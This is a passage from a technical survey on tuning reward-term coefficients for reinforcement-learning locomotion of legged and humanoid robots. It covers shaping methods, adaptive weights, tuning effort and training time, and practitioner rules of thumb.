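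This is a general limit of weighted sums. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) explains that a compromise can be impossible to improve in one objective without a loss in another, yet not be optimal for any choice of weights. This happens when the compromise lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. A policy that picks between the extremes at random can do better than such a compromise on average. In the example, choosing each of the first two actions half the time earns an average of 1.5 units of each reward, which is better than the third action. But a robot that alternates at random between a violent trot and a slow crawl does not produce the moderate walk an engineer wants.

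In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions and can switch between them as the weights change. They replace the sum with a formula that depends mostly on whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall from its best possible value. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the resulting returns change gradually with the weights. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but they tested a neural-network version on eight benchmark tasks with good results.

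Another proposal is to make the trade-off after training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one network for each reward and then average the networks' parameters in whatever proportion the user wants, so changing the proportion requires no new training. Their experiments are mostly on language and image models, with some on locomotion. The method needs all the networks to start from the same pretrained one, but most walking policies in this field start from random values, where such averaging tends to fail.

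Kim, Kim and Park (2023) come closest to mapping how two reward coefficients interact on walking robots, in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*. They trained two simulated four-legged robots with a grid of speed and torque coefficients, keeping the rest of the reward fixed. They used 28 combinations for Anymal, which weighs 25 kilograms in their simulation, and 16 for a 260-kilogram robot of their own design. They computed a gait score from torque, speed tracking, distance covered and how level the body was.

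For Anymal, the score rose gradually to a peak near the middle of the grid, which an engineer could have found by changing one coefficient at a time. For the heavy robot, the score dropped sharply. With the lowest speed coefficient, 2, the robot learned to stop in place whatever the torque coefficient was. Each robot's pattern was similar on rough ground and on stairs, so the patterns seem to depend more on the robot than on the terrain.

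Kim and colleagues attribute the stopping to the torque penalty, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the heavy robot also stopped at torque coefficients that appear to go down to 10⁻²⁰, where the penalty is negligible. Their reward also has a fixed penalty on joint motion, which wasn't in the grid and may have caused the cliff by outweighing the small speed reward.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

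Real training often violates the rule that raising a coefficient never worsens its own term. In the nine-run log, adding a slip penalty with a coefficient of 1 was followed by a slight rise in average slip, from 1.23 to 1.28 m/s. An ideal learner would not have slipped more, if average slip is a fair stand-in for the slip return. Each setting was run only once, so the increase most likely comes from the random seed.

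Seeds matter most near a jump, where a small change in a coefficient switches which action is best. In the example of Park and colleagues, with w₁ at 0.51, the best action yields a reward of 1.53 per step and the alternative yields 1.47. A real learner could easily settle on the alternative with one seed and might settle on the best action with the next. The engineer would see two different gaits from the same reward and might conclude that the coefficient has no effect, when it is in fact close to the value where the best action changes.

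Training can also end in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy would be better. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, probably ran into one when they trained the MIT Humanoid to run in simulation. With a baseline reward of eight terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward. They think this made it more stable sideways, which helped it avoid falls early in training. It kept running this way later, although it seemed to do worse in fast turns as a result. When they added the potential-based terms described below, the legs straightened and the baseline return was slightly higher. This suggests that the baseline reward didn't favour inward legs and that training had got stuck in a local optimum.

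The same comparison works as a test during tuning. The engineer records the unweighted return of every term for each finished policy, then scores all the policies with the coefficients used to train one of them, policy A. If another policy outscores A by more than the usual variation, A's training missed a better solution, and a fault in A's gait is weak evidence about its coefficients. If A scores highest, its training may still have missed a much better solution that none of the recorded policies found.

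Stopping training early has a similar effect. If Morgenstein is right that a robot responds to small penalties late in training, an engineer who watches only a short run will underestimate what those coefficients do. The engineer may raise them to get a visible effect, and they will then be too strong in the longer training run that produces the final policy.

Scaling all the reward coefficients together can also matter in practice. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring, and this bonus doesn't grow with the reward. Park and colleagues analyse a version of their problem with such a bonus, in which the learner chooses better actions more often, but not every time. Suppose the bonus has a coefficient of 1 and w₁ is 0.6. The first action then earns 1.8 and the second 1.2, so by their formula the learner picks the first about 1.8 times as often as the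 second. If we multiply both reward coefficients by 10, it picks the first about 400 times as often. Some implementations rescale the learning signal at every update, which removes much of this dependence on the scale of the reward.

When the total reward is clipped at zero, J* is still convex, but its slope is now the return of term i counted only over the unclipped steps. Raising a collision penalty therefore can't worsen the collisions on those steps, but it can still increase the total number of collisions if the robot moves them to steps where the reward is already clipped to zero.

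After an engineer raises a term's coefficient, even an ideal learner improves only that term's discounted sum over its training episodes. A robot can improve this sum for torque by falling early, which ends the episode, or by using less torque on slow commands and more on fast ones. Torque in a single rollout may therefore go up after the engineer raises its penalty, even if training has not failed.

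### Quantities without a term

A quantity with no term in the reward can drift. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that for almost every choice of positive coefficients, all the best policies have the same return on each term, though the policies themselves can differ. Two gaits may have the same returns for speed, torque and smoothness even though the robot swings its arms in one and holds them still in the other. The seed and the details of training then determine which gait the robot learns.

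More often, when a quantity has no term of its own, the other terms push it in some direction. Lifting a foot takes torque and joint acceleration, which most rewards penalize. On flat ground, lifting the foot higher than it needs to clear the floor adds almost nothing to the speed reward. Without a term for foot height, the best policy lifts its feet just enough not to trip, and a small bump on real ground may catch them.

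In the Isaac Lab discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user's Go2 robot lifted its feet only a little. The user wanted a proper trot and added an air-time term, after which the robot stopped stepping altogether. The user had also read papers that reported good walking on the Go2, but found that the papers' reward values didn't carry over from the older legged_gym code to Isaac Lab.

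The loss of stepping can be consistent with the rule for an ideal learner. If the term penalizes short steps, as described earlier, the robot raises the term's own return by not stepping. The rule applies to the formula, which didn't measure what the user wanted. But the user also tried lower thresholds, and a low enough one would have given longer steps a positive return. If stepping was then the better choice, training must have become stuck before finding it. The discussion doesn't include the data needed to decide between these explanations. Another user reported the same problem.

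Adding an air-time term after watching the robot is nonetheless standard advice. *Tutorial 6*, on Menlo's forum, recommends starting with speed tracking and an upright body, then adding air time to encourage foot lifting, then other gait terms to improve the walk. Menlo added the term to the Asimov humanoid's reward to discourage shuffling, and considers it suitable because the robot's legs are light enough for a dynamic walk. By the argument of the toy case, each added term can make the earlier coefficients unsuitable, so fixing the drift of one quantity tends to require retuning others.

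### Terms that reward improvement

Jeon and colleagues tested a way to add guidance without creating this conflict. An ordinary, or direct, term pays the robot at every step for being in a good state, such as having its body at the right height. A potential-based term pays it for getting into a better state and charges it for getting into a worse one:

P = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), Φ is the quantity that the direct term would have rewarded, s is the current state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. When we sum this term over a long episode with discounting, each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, which the policy can't influence. The term's return is therefore the same for every policy, so its coefficient can't affect which policy is best, but it can still affect how quickly the robot finds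 that policy.

Jeon and colleagues first tuned the eight baseline terms until the humanoid ran reasonably well, then fixed them. They added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and regular leg positions. These three were either all in direct form or all in potential-based form. They trained each version ten times and compared the policies on the baseline reward alone, so the size of the added terms didn't distort the comparison.

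The potential-based terms made learning only slightly faster, but more clearly improved consistency. The variance between the ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with the baseline reward alone. Both kinds of shaping corrected the inward legs, but policies trained with direct terms ended with slightly lower baseline returns than those trained without shaping. With the direct height term, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target. With the potential-based term, it ran at 0.639 metres, so that term constrained its height less.

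They then added one shaping term at a time and varied its coefficient from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large coefficients on direct terms, the robot satisfied the shaping term but earned less baseline reward. The term for an upright torso reduced the baseline reward most, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. With potential-based terms, the baseline reward changed far less over the same range.

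Part of this robustness may come from a change that Jeon and colleagues made to the formula. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they replaced it with 1 there, while the algorithm continued to discount rewards by 0.99. As a result, the shaping rewards no longer cancel completely. Over a long episode, the remainder is equivalent to a direct term with 1 − 0.99, or one hundredth, of the coefficient. The tuned potential-based height coefficient of 1.0 therefore has the same long-run effect as a direct coefficient of 0.01, while the direct version used 2.0. Even at ten times its tuned value, the potential-based term is equivalent to a direct coefficient of only 0.1, which is too small to rival the speed-tracking coefficient of 10.

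The result is still useful because the potential-based form gives the robot strong feedback on each improvement while having little long-run effect. A direct term with a coefficient of 0.01 would also leave the optimum nearly unchanged, but it would give the robot very little guidance. Engineers can use the potential-based form for terms that are only there to help the robot learn.

A term designed to leave the optimum unchanged is less suitable when the engineer wants the quantity itself. Someone who needs the body at 0.60 metres, perhaps to get through a low opening, has to accept a trade-off with speed, and such a term won't enforce it. The eight baseline terms, which include all the penalties on torque and abrupt commands, still had to be tuned by hand.

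### Coefficients that adjust themselves

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, let the coefficients change during training. The engineer chooses a threshold for each penalty in physical units, such as 0.2 radians of body roll. Their method, ROGER, then computes the coefficients from how close the robot is to each threshold. If Rᵢ is the estimated size of a penalty and τᵢ is its threshold, then as long as the squared ratios add up to less than 1:

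- coefficient of penalty i = (Rᵢ/τᵢ)²
- coefficient of the main reward = 1 − the sum of all the penalty coefficients

Suppose the robot rolls by 0.1 radians and pitches by 0.05, and both thresholds are 0.2. The coefficients are then 0.25 for the roll penalty, 0.06 for the pitch penalty and 0.69 for forward speed. If the roll grows to 0.2 radians, the speed coefficient drops to zero and the robot learns only to steady itself. The coefficients also change within each stride, as the body tilts and recovers.

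In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot, the Unitree B1, was trained with a reward for forward speed and penalties for roll and pitch. With ROGER, it reached about 0.6 m/s and exceeded a threshold once in 50,000 time steps. With fixed coefficients chosen by a systematic search, it reached about 0.3 m/s and exceeded a threshold three times in 25,000 steps. The paper reports a 50% gain in speed, which doesn't match these rounded figures. Training on speed alone gave the same final speed as ROGER but tilted the robot by more than 30 degrees. The real robot was then trained from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, and it never fell.

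An experiment on a simulated one-legged hopper tested adaptive penalties on torque and body tilt, both together and separately. With both penalties, the hopper used 57% less torque and tilted 59% less than with the benchmark's standard reward, and it travelled 20% further. Removing the tilt penalty left torque as low as before, but tilt returned to roughly its level under the standard reward. Removing the torque penalty instead had the reverse effect. So neither penalty made the other less effective.

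The drift also appeared on the real B1. Its reward had no term for foot height, and on flat ground the robot learned short steps with little foot lift. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong explain that such steps keep the robot stable while it explores. On a field of uneven steps, the robot at first failed to learn. They had to start training from a trot in place with higher foot lifts, which made up for the missing foot-height term.

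ROGER lets an engineer choose each penalty's threshold, such as a limit on roll, without knowing how large the other terms are. The terms still compete, because each added penalty takes its coefficient from the main reward. A new penalty at half its threshold lowers the speed coefficient by another 0.25, so four such penalties reduce it to zero. The method also assumes that the best gait has penalties near zero, which is plausible for body tilt but not for torque, since a robot can't walk without torque. It still worked for torque on the hopper, although it didn't prevent falls there.

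The experiments used only two penalties at a time. The B1's controller had a built-in rhythm generator that produced a regular gait, and the hip joints that move the legs sideways were locked. With a 20-term humanoid reward, the coefficients have to determine much more of the robot's motion, and many of the style terms have no natural limit in physical units to use as a threshold.

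## Time, training runs and mental effort

Changing one coefficient can mean retuning others, so engineers seldom finish in one pass. Tuning time is roughly the number of rounds times the length of each, and nobody seems to have measured both for a walking robot. The evidence consists of a few engineers' estimates, some run counts, and one controlled study that used a simulated spacecraft.

### Estimates from two days to several months

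The most specific estimate for a walking robot comes from Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained the four-legged ANYmal to follow speed commands, run fast and get up after a fall. They estimate that designing and tuning the reward and the robot's starting states for the walking policies takes about two days for someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning well. In that time, one computer can complete at most twelve of their four-hour training runs back to back.

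The policy for getting up after a fall took about a week to develop. Making the robot stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but the reward had to be revised several times to prevent hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. The person who trained the policy had also never worked with a real robot, so some of the extra days were due to inexperience.

Four years later, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* put the time for reward engineering at "often several months". Hwangbo is the corresponding author of this paper too, so a difference between laboratories probably doesn't explain the gap. The later estimate may cover more work, since it includes designing ten or more terms and tuning them until the controller is robust and moves naturally. Each estimate also suits its paper's argument, because the 2019 paper contrasts learning with conventional controllers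 that take months to develop, and the 2023 paper offers a way to avoid most reward tuning. Neither paper supports its estimate with a log or a count.

Elle Miller, who trains robot hands and arms, describes "endless months" of adjusting reward scales. On a first project, Miller spent nine months learning the tools and choosing a topic, then another nine doing the work and writing the paper. The project's log contains nearly 7,000 training runs, or about 13 a day over the 18 months. Those runs include all kinds of trial and error, such as adjusting the learning algorithm's settings, so the number spent on reward coefficients is unclear. Miller can now iterate on a new task in a day, so much of the original time went into learning how to do the work. An estimate of tuning time therefore means little unless the reader knows how experienced the engineer was.

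Run counts also include runs from which the engineer learned nothing. Khandelwal and Gupta report that in the DHAV1 search, simulator hangs stopped almost every rough-terrain run in the early waves. Even on smoother terrain, only 30% to 50% of runs finished initially, and wave 11 was the first in which every run finished. Without an agent, an engineer would have had to find and replace the hung runs between coefficient changes.

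### A controlled study of the effort

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured the effort of tuning directly, although not on a robot. They asked 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their work, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a small spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward has eight terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

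An expert, who was one of the researchers, watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing attempt in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find coefficients that matched the expert's preferences. After every change, the screen showed the return that the new coefficients gave to each clip. Five participants worked with these returns alone. The other six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score of how well the reward agreed with the expert:

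score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in which the reward gives the higher return to the clip that the expert preferred, and Q is the number in which it gives the higher return to the other clip. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the expert. This formula is called Kendall's tau-b. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. If a reward agrees with the expert on 80 of 100 pairs and disagrees on 20, the score is 0.6. With 75 agreements, 15 disagreements and 10 pairs tied only by the reward, the score is 60/√(90 × 100), or 0.63.

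Participants made an average of 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it. The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward with five seeds and tested them in 125 landings. On average, policies landed on the pad in 20% of trials for the group without the score and 63% for the group with it. The averages hide large differences between participants:

| Adjustments | Saw the score? | Final score | Landings on the pad |
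|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| 8 | No | 0.68 | 0% |
| 16 | Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| 19 | Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| 21 | No | 0.61 | 0% |
| 54 | No | 0.41 | 0% |
| 55 | Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| 79 | No | 0.24 | 0% |
| 80 | Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| 86 | No | 0.64 | 99% |
| 89 | Yes | 0.81 | 99% |

One person accounts for the entire 20% in the group without the score, and the other four got no landings on the pad. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test of whether the score helped. A two-sided test would roughly double that to 0.08. The group with the score also rated itself slightly more experienced in reward design, at 5.8 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the study is suggestive evidence that the score helps, but weak evidence of how much.

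More adjustments did not reliably give a better reward. Three of the four people who made at least 79 adjustments reached 99% or more, but the fourth got 0%, and someone else reached 100% after five.

Participants also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The average was 4.07 without the score and 2.81 with it, about 30% lower. Those who saw the score reported less effort and frustration and felt more successful. They answered immediately after tuning, before anyone had trained a policy on their final reward, so they didn't yet know whether their tuning had succeeded. A rising score may make an engineer feel less lost even when the reward is still bad.

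The main difference from tuning a robot is that participants never trained a policy between changes. Muslimani and colleagues left out training because it would have taken too long for an interactive study. The 11 participants made 512 adjustments in total, and each would have required at least one training run.

Leaving out training made each adjustment much faster but removed the evidence that robot engineers rely on most. Two participants ended with a coefficient that rewarded the spacecraft for moving away from the pad, and a third participant's coefficient rewarded crashing. None of the three rewards produced a landing on the pad. They also had the three lowest alignment scores, so the score reflected these errors, but only one of the three participants could see the score. A video of a trained policy would probably have revealed the problem immediately.

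The score was less informative about rewards without such obvious errors. One reward scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and always did. The score compares returns only on existing clips, but a policy trained on the reward can learn behaviour that none of them shows.

Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer fit the eight coefficients to the expert's 148 choices. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 70% of trials on average, which was not significantly different from the rate for participants who saw the score. Policies trained with the standard Lunar Lander reward landed in 100% of trials. Automatic fitting replaces dozens of adjustments with comparisons of video clips, but comparing clips also takes time, and somebody first has to produce clips that vary enough to be worth comparing.

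### How training runs became shorter

Training runs for walking robots have become far shorter since 2019, mainly because a graphics processor (GPU) can simulate thousands of robots at once. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which 4,096 simulated robots each contribute 24 steps to every policy update. The run's 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes and used 147 million steps, or about 34 days of robot time. Earlier policies for rough ground took 12 to 120 hours to train.

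Humanoids have since reached similar training times. Seo and colleagues train theirs on rough terrain in 15 minutes. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) go further by training a second network to predict how the robot will move. The policy learns mostly from these predictions, which take much less computation than the full simulation.

| Work | Robot and terrain | Training time | Hardware |
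|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | ANYmal | About 4 hours, at most 11 | One desktop computer |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | ANYmal, flat ground | Under 4 minutes | One workstation GPU |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | ANYmal, slopes, stairs and obstacles | Under 20 minutes | One workstation GPU |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Unitree G1 and Booster T1, rough ground | 15 minutes | One consumer GPU |
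| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Unitree G1, mildly rough ground | 2.5 minutes | One data-centre GPU |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Unitree G1, mildly rough ground | 46 seconds | Four data-centre GPUs |

The 46 seconds exclude start-up and compilation, which add 20 to 40 seconds if the compiled programs are already saved and up to about three minutes if they are not. This can more than double the wait for an engineer who changes one coefficient and trains again.

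The measured training time also ends before the gait is finished. Bohlinger and Peters measure the time until the robot follows commands well enough to reach a fixed target, which for forward and sideways speed is a tracking reward of 0.95 out of a possible 2. The robot continues to improve after that. Some faults appear only in longer runs. With an earlier version of their method, an engineer who stopped after one minute would have accepted a setup in which the robot began to sink into a crouch after about 45 minutes of training and fell in up to 61% of test episodes.

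Switching to a faster algorithm can require new coefficients. Bohlinger and Peters use a published set meant for FastSAC, one of the algorithms that Seo and colleagues use. This set weights the reward for staying up ten times as heavily as the PPO set for the same task.

### Whether shorter runs shortened tuning

Hwangbo and colleagues expected development time to keep falling as computers improved, because all the tuning happens in simulation. Rudin and colleagues expected instead that engineers could revise a training setup more often in the same time. No study compares how long the same engineers took to tune a reward before and after their simulator became faster, so the evidence for either prediction is indirect.

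The gain has a limit. In a hypothetical case where an engineer needs twelve rounds and spends ten minutes after each run inspecting the policy and choosing a change, that work alone takes two hours.

| Length of a training run | Time for twelve rounds | Share spent on inspection and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 hours | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 6 hours | 33% |
| 4 minutes | 2.8 hours | 71% |
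| 46 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93% |

Over about a dozen runs, cutting training time from four hours to four minutes per run saves almost two days, but cutting it further to 46 seconds saves less than 40 minutes. During a four-hour run the engineer can do other work or sleep, while a four-minute run leaves little time for anything except deciding what to try next. Faster training can therefore shorten a project while making each hour of it more tiring.

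Participants in the Lunar Lander study got their feedback immediately. They still made dozens of adjustments, and five of the eleven ended with a reward that never produced a landing on the pad. Choosing coefficients was still hard without the wait, although these participants had less information than an engineer who can watch a trained policy.

Engineers have also used faster simulation to do more training runs. Rudin and colleagues write that they used many runs to simplify the setup and keep only its essential parts. They still had to tune the coefficients, because the robot often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. Their tuned reward worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm, so the extra runs may have saved work on later robots. But they had to reduce the torque penalties for the much lighter Unitree A1 and add a reward for standing on one foot for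 the two-legged Cassie.

Some of the gain has gone into longer runs. At the speed Rudin and colleagues achieved, the 20,000 to 30,000 updates that Morgenstein recommends would take four to seven hours, about as long as the runs of 2019, and the 80,000 updates of Zhong and colleagues would take about 18 hours. Newer hardware is faster, but engineers don't always use the speed to keep training short. Seo and colleagues point out that preparing a humanoid policy for a real robot means training it with varied terrain, pushes and physical properties, which tends to bring training times back up to several hours. Tests on the real robot then reveal errors in the simulation, and the engineer has to correct them and train again.

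Extra runs can also make the engineer's conclusions more reliable. Testing twelve sets of coefficients with five seeds each takes 60 runs. On one machine, those runs take ten days at four hours each, which few engineers would spend on a single comparison, but only four hours at four minutes each.

Automated systems make the most use of short training runs. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a full search trains 40 policies, mostly on tasks other than walking. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) allows each search method 72 candidate rewards for making ANYmal or Cassie walk, and trains a policy on each for 800 updates. At Rudin and colleagues' training speed, one such search would take about 13 hours on a single GPU. Both papers set the number of runs in advance, so these totals don't show how many runs a good reward requires.

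*E-SDS* (2025), a system that writes rewards for humanoids using terrain measurements, produces its policies in under two hours. Its conclusion describes this as "a fraction of the time required for manual design" but gives no figure for the manual work, so the comparison rests on the same kind of estimate as the earlier figures of two days and several months.

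## What experienced engineers know and how they pass it on

Elle Miller needed months for a first robot-learning task and can now iterate on a new one in a day, so engineers evidently learn something that speeds up tuning. Practitioners have written some of it down in lecture slides, software manuals and blog posts, though they tend to present it modestly. Morgenstein calls reward tuning "very much an art and not a science". Stéphane Caron's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2025), put a seven-term reward under the heading "RewArt".

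### Typical sizes and how far to move

An experienced engineer knows roughly how much each term should contribute relative to the others. The reward on Caron's slide gives speed tracking a coefficient of 0.05, where many tables use about 1.0. This is reasonable because all its coefficients are small and only their ratios determine the best policy. Its torque penalty is 0.00002 times the sum of the absolute torques. If twelve joints exert 3 newton-metres each, the penalty is 0.0007, or 1.4% of the reward for perfect speed tracking. With coefficients of 0.00001 on squared torques and 1.0 on speed, the penalty for the same motion is about 0.1% of that reward. Relative to speed tracking, Caron's reward therefore penalizes torque about 13 times as heavily, although its penalty is smaller in absolute terms.

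The overall scale of the coefficients affects the learning algorithm, though it wouldn't affect an ideal learner. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a collection of one team's rules of thumb, recommends watching the value loss, which is the average squared error of the critic's predictions. If it doesn't settle below about 1, the team scales down all the coefficients together. Multiplying every coefficient by 10 multiplies this loss by 100 for equally good predictions. The algorithm also uses the critic's predictions to estimate returns, so large errors affect what the critic learns next.

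Some robot-training software shrinks rewards automatically. For example, mjlab multiplies each reward term by the length of a time step unless the user turns this off, according to its *Rewards* documentation. At 50 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, this reduces the discounted return of a robot that earns 1.5 per step forever from 150 to 3.

Written advice gives much less detail on how far to move a coefficient. The *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a third-party guide to the default settings for the Unitree G1 humanoid, recommends a stronger tilt penalty for a more cautious robot but doesn't say how much stronger. *Lab 5* from CS 123, a Stanford robotics course, has students update the reward weights, train, and then look at the policy and the curves, but leaves them to work out the size of the update.

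Caron's slides show why a small step in a coefficient can mislead. One slide has three training curves, for a parameter set to 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the parameter seems to account for the differences between them. The next slide adds a second run at 1,000,000, with a warning that the difference may only be the variance of training. A useful step therefore has to change the gait by more than a new random seed would.

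The search on the DHAV1 robot may contain an example. Khandelwal and Gupta report that stronger height and tilt penalties improved tracking up to −10 but became destructive at −12. It would be surprising for a 20% increase to turn the best setting into a ruinous one, and an unlucky seed or a simulator fault could produce the same results.

### Which fault to fix first

NVIDIA's recipe starts with the task reward, which gets the highest coefficient. The engineer adds style terms when the robot's behaviour looks ugly, then adds penalties on torque, joint limits and abrupt commands once the robot can learn the task. *Tutorial 6* on Menlo's forum gives the same order.

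Others also start with the task but differ on what comes next. CS 123's students first train a small four-legged robot called Pupper on speed tracking alone, then add a term for saving effort, and then work on the rest of the reward. The engineer in the nine-run log removed body contact before working on the gait. Nobody has compared these orders on the same robot.

Morgenstein advises choosing, wherever possible, terms that can be tuned independently, such as walking speed and foot height. The order of tuning matters less for such terms.

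### Ending the episode instead of penalizing a failure

Miller advises keeping rewards simple and avoiding penalties where possible. Miller thinks a result that depends on 15 task rewards is unlikely to be reproducible and probably won't carry over to other tasks. When a robot fails, Miller would rather end the episode than add a penalty like the −10 for a dropped ball.

Such a penalty can hurt early in training, when the robot earns little reward. Suppose a skilled robot hand earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. Dropping the ball already loses it 100 in discounted future reward, so an extra penalty of 10 changes little. A beginner that earns 0.02 per step loses only 2, so the same penalty is five times as large as the future reward it loses. Training then pushes the beginner strongly away from any motion that might drop the ball, including motions it needs to learn.

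Default settings for walking robots differ on the termination penalty. Isaac Lab's settings for the H1 humanoid, as listed in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, include a penalty of −200. The two tracking terms each have a coefficient of 1.0, so a robot that tracked perfectly would lose 200 in discounted future reward by falling, and the penalty doubles that loss. LeggedGym-Ex sets the penalty to zero by default and clips negative reward totals instead. Unitree's G1 settings also have no termination penalty, but they give the robot a reward of 0.15 for each step it survives.

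Morgenstein prefers a survival bonus to a termination penalty because the penalty is harder to reason about and tune. A large penalty may also spoil the gait. Morgenstein describes humanoids with "drunken robot syndrome", which keep taking small stutter steps to reorient themselves, and suggests they have learned to stay upright above all else because falling incurs their largest penalty.

When robots fall on purpose, NVIDIA recommends a larger termination penalty as an immediate fix, but describes changing the value assigned to future reward as more principled. The algorithm normally counts all future reward as zero when an episode ends in a fall. It can instead use the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to receive, so that ending the episode is neither a gain nor a loss. NVIDIA warns that a bad estimate distorts the returns of the steps leading up to the fall.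 The robot also needs another incentive to stay upright, since it loses nothing by ending the episode.

Miller's rule can't replace most of the penalties in a walking reward, because torque and jerkiness are matters of degree and every gait has some of both. A dropped ball or a fall, by contrast, is a single event that can end an episode. Of the 19 terms in the G1 settings, 14 are penalties, and NVIDIA calls the one on command changes the most important for moving a policy to a real robot. Miller objects to 15 *task* rewards, and only two of the G1's terms reward it for following commands, so the conflict over simplicity is also smaller than it looks.

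### When the fault lies outside the reward

Experienced engineers agree that people blame the reward too often, but they suspect different causes. Miller suspects the learning algorithm's settings and recommends tuning them early, with dedicated optimization software rather than by hand.

Morgenstein considers the usual PPO settings good enough and calls them "Nikita magic numbers", presumably after Nikita Rudin, whose team trained the ANYmal in minutes. Morgenstein instead blames poor system identification, the measurement of a robot's real masses, motors and friction so that the simulator matches them. The disagreement may come from the tasks. Engineers tuned those PPO settings on walking robots and have reused them there for years, whereas Miller was training robot hands and arms on new tasks.

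Two other teams support Morgenstein's emphasis on the robot model. Menlo reports that reward changes alone did not make its Asimov humanoid's walking policy work on hardware. The policy became usable only after the team made the simulated motors, timing and sensor inputs more like the real robot's. When hardware and simulation disagree, NVIDIA advises correcting the model rather than compensating with rewards. For example, too much friction or damping in the simulator can make a policy with violent commands look smooth until it runs on the real robot.

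NVIDIA lists several checks that need no training. The simulated robot should rest on the ground without jittering or drifting, and it should not creep when commanded to stand. The engineer should also drive every joint to its limits to catch wrong signs and units. These checks take far less time than a round of tuning and can rule out faults that changing the coefficients would not fix.

The amount of exploration noise in the commands is another early warning. Its standard deviation should fall during training as the policy learns which commands work. Morgenstein considers this the most important number to log, more important than the reward, and thinks all other tuning is pointless if it doesn't fall.

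Morgenstein usually suspects that the joint controller is too stiff. Suppose a motor can exert 20 newton-metres and its controller has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian. Commands 0.3 and 0.6 radians away from the joint's position both hit the torque limit, so the robot moves the same way for both and learns nothing from the difference. Morgenstein sets the stiffness so that the motor reaches its limit only when a command would move the joint across its entire range, then sets the damping to a twentieth of the stiffness. For a range of 2 radians, this gives a stiffness of 10 and a damping of 0.5.

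NVIDIA attributes the same symptom to the reward. The algorithm's small bonus for randomness always pushes the noise up. If the reward is erratic, the learning signals from different rollouts largely cancel out, so the bonus makes the noise grow. NVIDIA's preferred fix is a cleaner reward, followed by a smaller bonus. An engineer who sees the noise growing therefore knows that something is wrong, but not whether the reward, the bonus or the joint controller is responsible.

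The learning algorithm can also change the gait, as it did with FastTD3. Yi and colleagues got qualitatively different gaits from the same rewards with their own algorithm, which can explore coordinated movements of several joints.

### When to stop

Caron teaches students to monitor the average return and the average episode length, which both level off at their maximum if training goes well. Morgenstein trains well past this plateau to get a smoother gait, and the G1 defaults allow even longer runs, up to 50,000 updates.

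These rules cover when to end a training run, but not when to stop adjusting the coefficients. NVIDIA's tests come closest to a rule for that. The final settings should work with at least five seeds, and the policy should run in a second simulator before it runs on hardware. In the second simulator, the engineer checks whether the joint commands are aggressive or keep hitting torque and position limits. A policy can pass these tests and still walk in a way that somebody dislikes, and none of these guides defines an acceptable gait.

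### Coefficients copied from project to project

Engineers pass on much of this knowledge in configuration files. The guide *Adding a New Robot to LeggedGym-Ex* recommends copying an existing robot's files and modifying them as the fastest way to add a new one. The new robot then keeps all of the existing robot's numbers that the engineer doesn't change.

The table compares four sets of coefficients. The first is an example configuration for legged_gym, reproduced in Context7, an index of software documentation. The second comes from MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, which covers a four-legged robot in another framework. The other two are for the G1 and for Menlo's Asimov.

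| Term | legged_gym example | Go1 | G1 | Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | (none) |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Tilt | −5.0 | 0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Torque | −0.00001 | −0.00001 | (none) | −0.0002 |

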